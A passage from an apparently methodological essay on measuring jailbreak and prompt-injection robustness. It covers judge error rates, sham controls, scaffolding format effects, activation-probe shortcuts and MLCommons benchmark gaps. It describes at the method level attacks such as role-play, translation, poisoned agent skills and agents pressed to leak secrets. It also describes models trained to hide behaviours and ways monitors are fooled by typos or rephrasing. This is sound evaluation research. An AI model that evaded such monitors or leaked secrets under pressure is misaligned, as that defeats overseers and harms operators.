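| Same in both (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.1) | 4% and 44% | 13.2% and 45.2% | 32 points |
| FPR rises from 0.02 to 0.25 (TPR 0.9) | 5% and 5% | 6.4% and 28.3% | 21.9 points |
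| TPR falls from 0.9 to 0.1 (FPR 0.02) | 5% and 45% | 6.4% and 5.6% | −0.8 points |

In the middle row, the attack has no effect on safety, yet the probe shows a delta of about 22 points. False positives distort results most when true failures are rare, because nearly every response is then a true pass that the judge could wrongly flag. In the bottom row, the attack makes the model far less safe, but the probe shows no delta.

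A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make their failure rates look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both truly fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the observed failure rates are 60% and 46%. Those figures imply that the judge catches 90% of true failures and wrongly flags 30% of passes on the first system, against 76% and 16% on the second. The same could happen between the two conditions of a probe.

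### Attacks that raise false positives

The translation attack in the earlier table is an example of this. On Llama 2, its delta is 92 points with the keyword judge and 2 points with the rubric judge. Nguyen and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 final responses their scoring model had selected from Vicuna only translated the request back into English. For example, when asked in another language for a letter falsely accusing someone to their employer, the model replied with a garbled English version of the request. The keyword judge counts such a reply as a failure because it contains no refusal phrase. This error rarely occurs in the clean condition, because a plain English request gives the model no reason to translate.

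The rubric judge is probably much closer to the truth here, but nobody had checked it against independent labels in this setting. Judges also differ in more than strictness. The classifier recorded no successes for DeepInception on any of three models, while the rubric judge recorded successes on 37% of the same cases.

Other attacks cause scoring errors by confusing the model. Chouldechova and colleagues describe jailbreaks that add strings of near-random characters. These strings may lead a model to invent an irrelevant or meaningless answer that common judges then score as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a judge that flagged responses containing only a marker for an unknown word or the end of the text. Its developers noticed these responses and filtered them out.

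*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how common such errors are by running several attacks, and repeated plain requests, on four open models. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of these, or 22%, were really harmful (the text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses). Best-of-N is an attack that makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for false positives, and the lowest afterwards.

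The title refers to four other judges, which did little better than chance on a balanced sample of the labelled responses. This result overstates how bad they are in general, because the sample included only responses that the first judge had flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals. The sample also provides no information about harmful responses that the first judge missed. For Llama 3.1 8B, responses to requests without an attack were among the hardest to score, so an evaluator can't assume that scores are more accurate in the clean condition.

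Judges make fewer errors on less selected responses, but still too many to ignore. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six published judges on two sets of human-labelled responses to attacks. The best judge, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the response answers each. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of the unsuccessful responses in the first set and 3.9% in the second. The second set consists of 330 responses that are not refusals and whose success is harder to determine. On that set, the JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate, but Mu's figures imply that 30 of the 85 responses it flagged were false positives. Both sets contain only responses to attacks, so they provide error rates for the attacked side of the delta but not for the clean side.

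Studies define a successful attack differently, so they disagree about which verdicts are errors. Annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not work. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) also checks whether the instructions are valid, and reclassifies a substantial fraction of benchmark successes as invalid. *JailMeter* (2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if the model satisfies the harmful request as fully as it would a benign one. Flagging fluent but useless bomb-making instructions could thus be a true positive by the first standard and a false positive by the other two. The evaluator has to choose a standard before calculating TPR and FPR.

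### Attacks that hide real failures

A judge can also miss failures when an attack changes how they look. Bin Safi gave eight language models the same responses and asked each to label them as refusals, evasions, compliance or gibberish. The responses came from 100 harmful requests in nine kinds of attack. On one set of 900 responses, the share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% with Llama 3.1 8B as judge to 24.8% with gpt-oss-20b. The requests had all been refused when asked plainly, so an evaluator who took the clean rate as zero would get a delta of about 1 point or 25 points from the same responses, depending on the judge.

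The smaller judges mostly mislabelled compliant answers as "evasive". Their instructions defined evasion partly as deflecting into fiction, role-play or educational overviews, and several of the attacks elicited harmful answers in those forms. Bin Safi's reference judge, another language model, labelled 26 answers to fictional prompts in this set as compliant, but two of the smaller judges labelled none of them compliant. Human labellers found more compliance in a sample than the reference judge did (27.1% against 16.5% on the same items), so the reference judge, though not ground truth, is unlikely to have overstated compliance.

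Agreement figures can hide the problem. On another 900 responses, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference 78% of the time without labelling a single response as compliance. This was possible because 71.6% of the reference labels were refusals, so a judge that always answered "refusal" would have agreed on all of those. Bin Safi recommends reporting the number of responses in each category, which is easy to do. Here the count would have shown 180 responses that were not refusals and none that complied, which would have been a strong reason to read those 180.

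### Labels and corrections for each condition

To find out whether an attack changed a judge's error rates, people have to label responses from both conditions. Labellers should see the original request and the response but not which condition it came from. Some responses will reveal the condition through their style, such as pirate speech, but hiding the attack prompt still helps. The evaluator can then report TPR and FPR for each condition, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend for each system and attack. A judge that guided the attack's search is a poor choice for final scoring, because the search may have found responses that the judge scores wrongly.

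With error rates in hand, the evaluator can solve the earlier equation for the true rate:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes it for language-model judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states that the correction requires TPR and FPR to differ. If they are equal, the judge flags true failures and true passes at the same rate, so its flags provide no information about the true failure rate.

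In the example where the FPR rises to 0.25, the correction gives (0.064 − 0.02)/0.88 = 5% for the clean condition and (0.2825 − 0.25)/0.65 = 5% for the attacked one. This removes the false delta of 22 points. If the evaluator had measured the judge's errors only on clean responses and used them for both conditions, the attacked rate would become (0.2825 − 0.02)/0.88, or about 30%. The corrected delta would then be 25 points, which is worse than the 22 points without correction.

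*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this kind of failure in real data. The study compared two models' accuracy on academic questions and used TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J, to summarise how well the judge scored each model's answers. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models could reverse the sign of the estimated difference in accuracy, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each side of a comparison and distrusting shared corrections when the values differ. For a delta, the two sides are the clean and attacked conditions.

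Correction also has a price in precision. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates, based on this standard error:

SE(α) = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)

Here p is the observed failure rate, n is the number of items, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled true passes and true failures. For the attacked condition above, with 50 items and 100 labelled responses of each kind, the estimate is 5% with a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The correction has removed the bias, but the estimate is too imprecise to be of much use.

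With a probe of 50 items, the evaluator would do better to have people read all 100 responses and skip the correction. The correction makes more sense for probes with thousands of items, where labelling everything is impractical. An alternative that takes less work is to label only the pairs in which the judge's verdict changed, since only they contribute to the delta. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had two people label both responses in every such pair for Qwen1.5-MoE, without telling them which version of the model wrote each response. The 18.4-point rise fell to 13.6 points, so the effect was real but the judge had overstated it by about a third. Labelling only changed pairs can still miss failures, because if the judge passes the baseline response and then wrongly passes the response under attack, nobody reads that pair.

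## What else changes when an attack is added

Suppose people have read every response in the worked example and confirmed that every verdict is right. The 21 extra failures under the role-play attack are then real, because the model gave harmful help that it had refused when asked plainly. But the attack also made each prompt several times longer, asked for fiction, gave the model a character to maintain while answering, and told it to be accommodating. Any of these changes could have caused some of the failures. An evaluator who wants to know what the probe responds to has to separate their effects.

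### The sham condition

In the example, a sham condition could leave out the harmful part of the attack by putting each request into a role-play frame of the same length and in the same position, with a lighthouse keeper of old-fashioned manners in place of the character who answers everything. The request itself stays the same. The corrected contrast is:

Δ(corrected) = FR(attacked) − FR(sham)

The ordinary delta is the sum of this contrast and whatever the sham does by itself:

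FR(attacked) − FR(clean) = [FR(attacked) − FR(sham)] + [FR(sham) − FR(clean)]

If the model fails 3 of the 50 items under the sham, the harmful part of the attack accounts for 38 of the 40 points and the frame accounts for 2. If it fails 15, the harmful part accounts for 14 points and the frame for 26, so most of the delta would have appeared with any character.

The corrected contrast is often much smaller than the delta, so it takes more items to detect. Suppose that, of the same 50 items, the model fails 22 under attack and 15 under the sham, a difference of 14 points. It fails 10 items only under attack and three only under the sham. The paired standard error is then 6.9 points, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 28 points, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.09. Fifty items are therefore too few to establish the corrected contrast, although they were enough to establish the ordinary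 delta clearly.

Failures under the sham still count, because a model that explains to a fictional lighthouse keeper how to make a nerve agent is unsafe, and a probe for refusing harmful requests should record that. But a high failure rate under the sham means that the model's refusals are weak against fiction in general, so the result provides much less evidence about the particular attack. An evaluator should therefore report all three failure rates as well as the corrected figure.

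The right sham depends on the attack. For an instruction planted in a web page, the evaluator can put a sentence of the same length in the same place that contains no instruction, such as a note about opening hours. A harmless instruction ("end your answer with the word thanks") would be a poor sham, because a system that follows it has failed to ignore planted instructions. Encoding attacks are harder to match because the encoding is itself the attack. One option is to leave the request in plain words and add an encoded harmless passage of the same length beside it, which tests whether decoding alone is enough to disrupt the model's behavior.

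A sham can also be too strong. If playing a lighthouse keeper weakens the model's refusals in the same way as playing a character who answers everything, the corrected contrast will understate the attack's effect. No sham matches an attack in everything but its harmful part, so it makes sense to run several, each keeping a different feature of the attack.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, ran conditions that fit this scheme well. An AI agent holds a secret, such as a token for deploying software, and its operator has told it never to share the secret. In the clean condition the agent works alone on a short status report. In the sham condition a second agent joins its channel and asks only about ordinary details of the task. In the attacked condition the second agent asks for the secret, for up to 20 rounds. The judge is an exact search for the secret in the agent's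 output, so there is very little room for scoring errors. (In two episodes across the development and test sets, the search counted a leak although the agent had only written the value back into the file where it belonged.)

In the development runs with Qwen3-32B, the agent leaked in none of 25 clean episodes, none of 53 sham episodes and 66 of 152 attacked episodes. The delta and the corrected contrast are both 43 points, so the leaks can't be attributed to the mere presence of a second agent in the channel. With no leaks in 53 episodes, the true sham rate could still be as high as about 5%, but that is small compared with 43%. To separate the effect of the request from that of persistence, Raghav would need another condition in which the second agent asks for the secret once and then drops the subject.

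### Loss of ability

An attack can make a task harder as well as more dangerous. A model confused by the added difficulty will fail more often if failure means omitting something good, such as a correct answer or a warning to the user. But if failure means committing a specific harmful act, confusion may lower the failure rate, because the model has to be competent enough to carry out the act.

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures both the harmful act and the ability to do the task. It tests agents that use "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. The user's request is harmless, and the attack is in the skill or the files around it. For each of the 155 cases, a separate script searches what the agent produced for traces of the unsafe act.

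On 60 of these cases, Jin and colleagues compared one agent's runs under attack with its runs on the original tasks with clean skills. The agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, fully completed 50.0% of the tasks in the clean runs and 31.7% under attack. A probe that counted unfinished tasks as safety failures would have shown a delta of 18 points from this drop in completion alone.

The benchmark's scripts avoid that mistake, and the attacked runs can be divided by both results:

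| | Unsafe act found | No unsafe act found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task fully completed** | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| **Task not fully completed** | 15 | 26 | 41 |
| **Total** | 23 | 37 | 60 |

The attack succeeded in 42% of the 19 runs that completed the task and 37% of the 41 that did not. If the unsafe acts were a by-product of the agent breaking down, they should be concentrated in the runs that did not complete the task, and they aren't. This is decent evidence that the scripts detect something other than lost ability, though with so few runs a moderate difference could easily be missed. The 19 completed runs also exclude any in which the attack took over the agent so thoroughly that it abandoned the task, so 42% is not a reliable estimate of the success rate for attacks that leave ability intact.

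Jin and colleagues give no unsafe-act count for the clean runs, so the 38% in the table's bottom row (23 of 60) is an attack success rate, not a delta. The clean completion rate comes from 47 runs, which they weighted to match the 60 attacked cases. A sham condition, using the same skill with harmless extra files of the same kind, would have been more informative because it would show how much of the drop in completed tasks comes from having extra files.

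A sham adds suspect features without the attack. An evaluator can also work from the other side, by keeping the attack and taking one feature out. Jin and colleagues did this with the supporting files in the same 60 cases:

| What the files contribute | Cases | Successful attacks with files (mean of three runs) | Successful attacks without files |
|---|---|---|---|
| They carry the attack's text | 25 | 7.3 | 6 |
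| They make it look authoritative | 15 | 7.7 | 8 |
| They do part of the work, for example through a script or a poisoned memory | 20 | 11.3 | 1 |

Fake records and approvals apparently added little to the attacks that used them, at least in 15 cases. The fall from 11.3 to 1 in the last row is harder to interpret because the unsafe act may no longer have been possible without the script. If so, the result doesn't show whether the agent would have resisted.

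### Format

Other failures occur because the attack changes the form of the question. In a multiple-choice probe, the model passes by choosing the safe option. An attack that tells the model to reply in verse may produce a reply that matches none of the options. If the probe's rules count this as a failure, the delta grows even though the model has not endorsed anything unsafe.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) studied a similar effect in a large experiment that tested scaffolds instead of attacks. Gringras registered the hypotheses and main analysis plan before collecting the data. A scaffold is software that wraps a model and divides, repeats or checks its work. Six models answered four safety benchmarks directly and through three scaffolds. Of 62,808 records, 60,112 remained for analysis after exclusions. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage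 point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it from 75.9% to 68.6%.

In map-reduce, the model splits a question into sub-questions, a separate "worker" call to the same model answers each one, and a final call combines the answers. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the splitting step tended to drop the answer options. In 150 runs that Gringras traced, signs of answer options appeared in 75 of the original questions but in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts. The final call received the full question, but it had to choose an option using worker answers that were mostly produced without the options.

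Gringras tested how much this mattered by restoring the options to every worker's prompt and running five models on 200 items from two of the benchmarks, BBQ (social bias) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
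| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

For the five models combined, map-reduce lowered scores on these items by 17 points, or by 7 points when the options were restored. The 17-point loss is larger than in the full experiment because most of the loss there came from these two benchmarks. The shares for single models are imprecise. For GPT-5.2, the 95% interval runs from 4% to 67%.

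Gringras warns against treating the remaining 7 points as the true loss of safety, because the instruction that restored the options also changed the workers' prompts in other ways, and whatever it failed to recover could have several causes. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier account of the same experiment, went further, concluding that the scaffold finding was really a format finding. It reported a recovery of 40 to 89% and did not mention a model with no recovery. The figures now support its conclusion for Opus 4.6 but not for Llama 4.

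The experiment also includes something close to a sham control for reasoning length. Prompting five models to reason at length, with the question whole and the options in place, changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points. On the same 200 items, map-reduce lowered those models' scores by 5.5 to 30 points, so extra reasoning can't account for the drop.

Even a small share of unreadable answers can reverse a result. ReAct is a scaffold that lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. With it, the share of Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice answers that the scoring program couldn't read rose from 1.0% to 3.4%. Counting these answers as unsafe gives a loss of 1.6 points, but leaving them out gives a gain of 0.6. When an attack's delta is only a few points, an evaluator should calculate it both ways.

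A change in format can also hide a loss of safety. Gringras gave five models the same items in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended versions scored 4.8 points safer on BBQ, 5.7 points safer on TruthfulQA and 19.6 points safer on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. An attack that pushed a model out of the multiple-choice format could therefore weaken its safety and still leave the score unchanged. But these gaps reflect differences in both format and scoring, because a fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones. The gaps also depend on details of the analysis, and the earlier account put the one on BBQ at 16.2 points.

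Running the attack on a task with no safety content can reveal such side effects, but only if they would affect that task too. Gringras included 500 factual questions about AI for this purpose, and no scaffold lowered scores on them significantly. However, these questions, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism, had only two options, and a worker can probably answer them without seeing the options.

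### Willingness to refuse

Many attacks simply urge the model to answer. In terms of signal detection theory, such an attack may raise the criterion c, making the model less inclined to refuse anything, without lowering d′, which measures how well its refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. In this invented example, the attack moves only the criterion:

| | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
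| Unsafe requests refused | 95% | 74% |
| Safe requests refused | 20% | 3% |
| d′ | 2.49 | 2.52 |
| c | −0.40 | 0.62 |

The delta is 21 points and d′ stays at about 2.5. If users send equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests, the model gets 12.5% of them wrong in the clean condition and 14.5% under attack, so the attack mostly replaces one kind of error with another.

Whether this counts against the probe depends on what it is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure refusal of harmful requests, the result is valid. The model now answers 26 in 100 harmful requests, up from 5, and that increase matters whether or not d′ changed. But the result would be misleading as a measure of how well the model recognises harmful requests, because recognition, as far as refusals reveal it, is as good as before. The remedy also depends on whether the criterion or d′ has changed. A stricter system prompt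 (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) might undo a change in the criterion, but if d′ has fallen, it can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

Criterion shifts also make deltas hard to compare across models. Under the theory's assumptions, raising c by 1 while d′ stays fixed lowers z(H) by 1, where H is the share of unsafe requests refused. How much H falls depends on its starting value. A model that refuses 99.5% of unsafe requests would drop to about 94%, a delta of 5 points. One that refuses 95% would drop to 74%, and one that refuses 70% would drop to 32%, a delta of 38 points. The attack shifts the criterion equally in all three models, but the delta is about seven times as large for the last as for the first, which could be mistaken for a difference in the attack's strength.

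An evaluator needs a fair number of requests to use these measures. With 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests per condition, the difference between the two values of d′ in the table has a standard error of about 0.4 (treating the conditions as independent). The data would be compatible with a fall in d′ of about 0.7, so they would not show that d′ is unchanged.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* provides evidence that ordinary instructions mostly move the criterion. Thirteen models received the same requests under eight families of system prompt, including one that put refusing first and one that put answering first. Each family had three levels of clarity, from vague to explicit with a fallback rule for doubtful cases. The average criterion was 0.302 with the refusing prompts and 0.553 with the answering prompts, and it was lower with the refusing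 prompts in all 13 models. Clearer prompts also lowered the criterion, from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41 with no significant change.

The choice of prompt family affected d′, but much less than it affected the criterion. Partial η², the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for, was 0.080 for d′ and 0.286 for the criterion. Differences between models were far larger on both measures.

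If d′ is about 2.37, criteria of 0.302 and 0.553 correspond to refusing roughly 81% and 74% of unsafe requests. A legitimate change of system prompt could therefore produce a gap of about 7 points. This gives a rough idea of how large a delta should be before an evaluator attributes it to something specific to the attack. A good sham for an attack that urges compliance would be a polite instruction to answer directly where possible.

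These figures come from prompts that were not attacks, and an attack that disguises a request may well lower d′. The study put every response other than a refusal into one category, so a clarifying question counted the same as compliance. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did the initial labelling, and in a check of 105 responses the final labels matched a human rater's only 69% of the time. Three leading proprietary models received only 28 to 30 requests each because of the cost.

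Gringras's results on BBQ show how a probe with only one kind of item can miss such a shift. Some BBQ passages leave the answer open, so the unbiased reply is that it can't be determined, while others contain the answer. A scaffold in which a second call criticises the first for bias and other faults raised accuracy on the open passages from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on the passages with an answer. A probe made only of open passages would have shown a small gain in safety.

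A further experiment suggests that the wording of the criticism matters more than the extra calls. Gringras ran chains of calls that differed only in their review instructions, with a chain that passed answers through without review as the sham. Compared with the sham, light review instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered it by 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) to 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2), as models began to reply that the answer was unknown when the passage contained it. Comparing the aggressive chain with a single direct call would have mixed the effect of the instructions with the effect of the extra calls.

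### Surface cues in activation probes

Activation probes have a similar weakness, which researchers can examine more directly by changing the input and checking at once whether the reading changes. They usually report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under the assumptions behind d′, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so a d′ of 2.5 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96.

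A probe can reach a perfect AUROC by detecting a single tag. Suppose a researcher wants to detect whether a model thinks it is being observed, and creates the two conditions by putting one of two tags in the system prompt. An activation probe trained on these prompts reaches an AUROC of 1.00. When the researcher deletes the tag, AUROC falls to 0.50. As a sham, the researcher instead deletes a random stretch of text of the same length, which leaves AUROC close to 1.00 and so rules out the possibility that deleting any text of that length would have caused the drop.

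The activation probe clearly depends on the tag, but it may be detecting either the tag's wording or a belief that the model formed because of the tag. Deleting the tag, the model's only clue that someone is watching, would remove the belief as well, so even a good probe's score would fall to 0.50. To find out which the probe detects, a researcher would have to tell the model in other words that someone is watching, or include the tag in a context where it means nothing.

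In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on activation probes that classify requests as harmful or harmless. They used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes were at least 98.6% accurate on the original data but 8% to 37% accurate on the harmless rewrites, so they flagged 63% to 92% of the rewrites as harmful.

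In one case, an activation probe on Gemma 3 4B was 99% accurate on the original data and 24.4% accurate on the rewrites. If the 99% applies equally to harmful and harmless requests, the probe flagged 99% of harmful requests and 1% of ordinary harmless ones, a gap of 98 points. It flagged 75.6% of the rewrites, which serve as a sham, so the gap between harmful requests and rewrites is about 23 points. Most of the original gap thus came from the way people phrase harmful requests.

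Two further results support this reading. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites so that they no longer followed the pattern of the originals, accuracy recovered to 82.7% on the same data and to between 90% and 100% on most of the other combinations tested. A simple classifier that only counts short sequences of words, with no access to activations, scored above 95% on most of the original datasets. The training data probably encouraged the shortcut, since the harmless examples came from general instruction sets and few would have resembled a harmful request in form. Separately, the activation probes flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions that contained violent words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

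A harmless change can also make an activation probe miss attacks. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi added about three common typos to each message. The model's response stayed substantively the same, but an activation probe that reads a single position in the text detected 12.0 percentage points fewer planted instructions at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms. The typos disturbed the activations most at the misspelled word, and the effect mostly faded within about ten tokens (words or parts of words). David and colleagues therefore added a short fixed ending for the probe to read, which closed 95% of the gap. They tested detection on only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Typos are a convenient sham for evaluators because they change the input without changing the request or the substance of the response.

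An activation probe can still perform well under better controls. Raghav trained one to predict, before the agent writes anything, whether its next output will leak the secret. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 on test episodes with Qwen3-32B, even though Raghav compared each leaking call only with calls from the same scenario and round. A detector using only the scenario and round would have scored exactly 0.5.

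However, a classifier given only the text of the latest message scored 0.96, so reading the activations added little. Raghav also found that the activation probe raised alarms when the agent was about to share permitted information. The probe had apparently learned to detect disclosure more than rule-breaking, which testing only on episodes with a forbidden secret could not have revealed.

### Labels for the set-up and labels for the behaviour

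Whether a detector learns the intended property also depends on how its builders label the runs. Suppose an AI research assistant reads a set of documents, one of which contains a planted instruction. A construction label records what the evaluator put into the run, in this case whether the planted document was present. A behavioural label records what the system then did, such as whether the assistant carried out the instruction.

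Construction labels and behavioural labels can differ a great deal. In Raghav's development runs with Qwen3-32B, the second agent pressed for the secret in 152 episodes, but the first agent did not reveal it in 86 of them. A construction label would mark all 152 as positive. An activation probe trained on such labels could get a perfect score by detecting the request for the secret, yet do no better than chance at predicting which agents reveal it. Raghav used behavioural labels, marking the individual call in which the secret appeared.

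The same mismatch arises when a delta is used to validate a safety probe. The evaluator labels each run clean or attacked according to whether it includes an attack, so a large delta shows that the probe's verdicts tend to agree with those labels. In the worked example, where every verdict is now correct, the model behaved safely on 28 of the 50 attacked items and unsafely on two of the clean ones. A judge that ignored the responses and only detected the role-play frame would fail all 50 attacked items and pass all 50 clean ones. Its delta would be 100 points instead of 40, but it would misjudge 30 of the 100 responses.

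## What small, zero and negative deltas mean

A probe that scores every response correctly will still have a delta of zero if the system refuses attacked requests as reliably as plain ones. A large delta shows that the probe can register failures, but a small one doesn't show that the probe is at fault. Other common explanations are that the system is robust, that the attack is weak or badly built, or that the system already fails so many items in the clean condition that the attack can add few more failures.

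### Four causes and how to separate them

| Cause of the small delta | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid probe | Give the judge responses that people have confirmed as failures, or run the probe on a system built to fail | The probe misses the planted failures |
| Robust system | Run the same probe and attack on a system with a confirmed weakness to that attack | The delta is large on that system |
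| Weak or badly built attack | Run a stronger attack on the same system and items | Confirmed failures rise sharply |
| High clean failure rate | Check the clean rate, then try items that the system passes in repeated clean runs | The clean rate is high, and the delta grows on the new items |

How far a small delta should lower an evaluator's confidence depends on how robust she expects the system to be. Take the earlier invented figures, with a 40% chance that the probe is valid, 40% that it tracks the attack's wording and 20% that it is broken. The chances of a large delta were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.01 respectively. If the delta turns out small, the probability that the probe is valid falls to:

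(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.99) = 0.04 / 0.358 ≈ 11%

But the figure of 0.9 depends on the attack usually working. Against a model that resists most attacks, a valid probe might give a large delta only 20% of the time. With the other figures unchanged, the probability that the probe is valid after a small delta is 0.32/0.638, or about 50%, up from the 40% she started with.

The most informative test of a small delta is usually to run the same items, attack and judge on a system known to be vulnerable to that attack. The evidence of its vulnerability must come from outside the probe, for example from people who have read its harmful answers to the attack. If the delta is large on the vulnerable system, the small delta on the first system probably reflects robustness to that attack. If it is small on both, the evaluator can give the judge some answers already confirmed as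 failures. The judge is faulty if it passes them, but if it flags them, the problem may still be in the items or the attack.

An evaluator can also build a system that ought to fail. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bloom* to validate a tool that generates test scenarios for any behaviour a researcher specifies. They compared ordinary Claude models with versions whose system prompts gave them one of ten odd behaviours, and the tool separated the two in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, where, according to Anthropic, manual review found that the ordinary model promoted itself at a similar rate to the prompted one. The gap was small because the clean rate was high, but an evaluator looking only at the gap would have blamed the test.

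A system prompt may produce an obvious version of a behaviour, so catching it is weak evidence that a probe would catch a subtle one. Researchers at Anthropic made harder targets by training secret behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B and then training the models not to confess to them. The models showed the behaviours well above the original model's rate but confessed on only about 1% or 2% of held-out prompts, depending on the training method. A probe that asked these models about their behaviour would find almost nothing, and because the researchers had trained the behaviour in, they would know the probe had failed.

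The choice of attack can matter just as much. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 3 8B failed 2.5% of requests without an attack, 0% under one attack and 23% under another. The deltas are −2.5 and +20.5 points. An evaluator who had tried only the first attack might have discarded a good probe.

In its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether planted text could hijack an AI agent. To avoid relying on weak attacks, CAISI used a development set to choose the best of 31 public attacks for each model, task and place where the text could appear. It then measured the chosen attack's success on separate test scenarios. A low success rate is therefore much less likely to be due to a poor choice of attack, though an attack outside the 31 might still succeed.

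### Floor and ceiling effects

If a system fails C% of items in the clean condition, its delta must lie between −C and 100 − C points. A system that fails 90% of items in the clean condition can have a delta of at most 10 points, even if it fails every item under attack (a ceiling effect). A system that fails no items in the clean condition can't have a negative delta (a floor effect).

Zero failures in both conditions may mean that the protection is good or only that the requests were mild. With only 50 attacked items, the true failure rate under attack could still be about 6%.

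By contrast, an attack can produce a negative delta only by removing failures that occur without it, so negative deltas are most likely on items the system already fails fairly often.

### The MLCommons results

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 (October 2026) reports small, large and negative deltas under the name Resilience Gap. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Three have at most 31 billion parameters, and five have more.

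The 264 seed prompts cover 11 hazards, with 24 prompts for each. Maple and colleagues started from about 12,000 public prompts, ran them on 12 systems, and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. They ranked the remaining prompts by how many systems had responded safely and took the top 75 per hazard. Two reviewers then chose 24 from each 75 that were clear and easy to transform. This procedure removes many requests that are too mild to produce harm. It also favours requests that most systems refuse, which leaves plenty of room for an attack to increase the number of unsafe responses.

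The study included 12 attacks, but the analysis excludes one because a limitation of the automated judge affected it. That attack was the only one in the category "content framing and deception", so the category has no result.

Across all systems, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. This average describes most of the systems poorly. The three smaller ones had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must average close to zero. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, and GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. Each system's clean rate comes from 264 responses. If GPT-OSS's clean rate was near the average, the standard error of its gap is roughly 2 points, so a gap of 3.3 points is compatible with no effect.

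The same prompts, attacks and judge registered many more failures on the smaller systems than on the larger ones. An evaluator who had tested only the larger systems could easily have concluded that the prompts or the judge were useless. Someone would still have to read the smaller systems' responses to confirm that the failures were real, because a small model may also give more of the confused answers that judges misread.

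Results were much more uniform in version 0.5 than in version 1.0. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that 35 of 39 text systems received lower safety grades under attack, and MLCommons states elsewhere that none of the 39 matched its clean score. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the fall from 19.8 points in version 0.5 as evidence that models have become safer. The systems, seed prompts, attacks and judge all changed between versions. According to MLCommons, version 0.5 tested its text systems on 1,200 clean prompts across twelve categories, without the new selection procedure. The change of systems alone could account for much of the fall, since the three smaller systems in version 1.0 have about the same average gap as the whole earlier panel.

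### Why hazards differ

The gaps also differ a good deal between hazards. The last column of this table gives each gap as a share of the largest increase the attacks could have produced over the clean rate.

| Hazard | Clean unsafe | Attacked unsafe | Gap (points) | Gap as share of room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent Crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 | 15.3% |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 | 14.7% |
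| Intellectual Property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 | 10.0% |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 | 2.3% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 | 5.0% |
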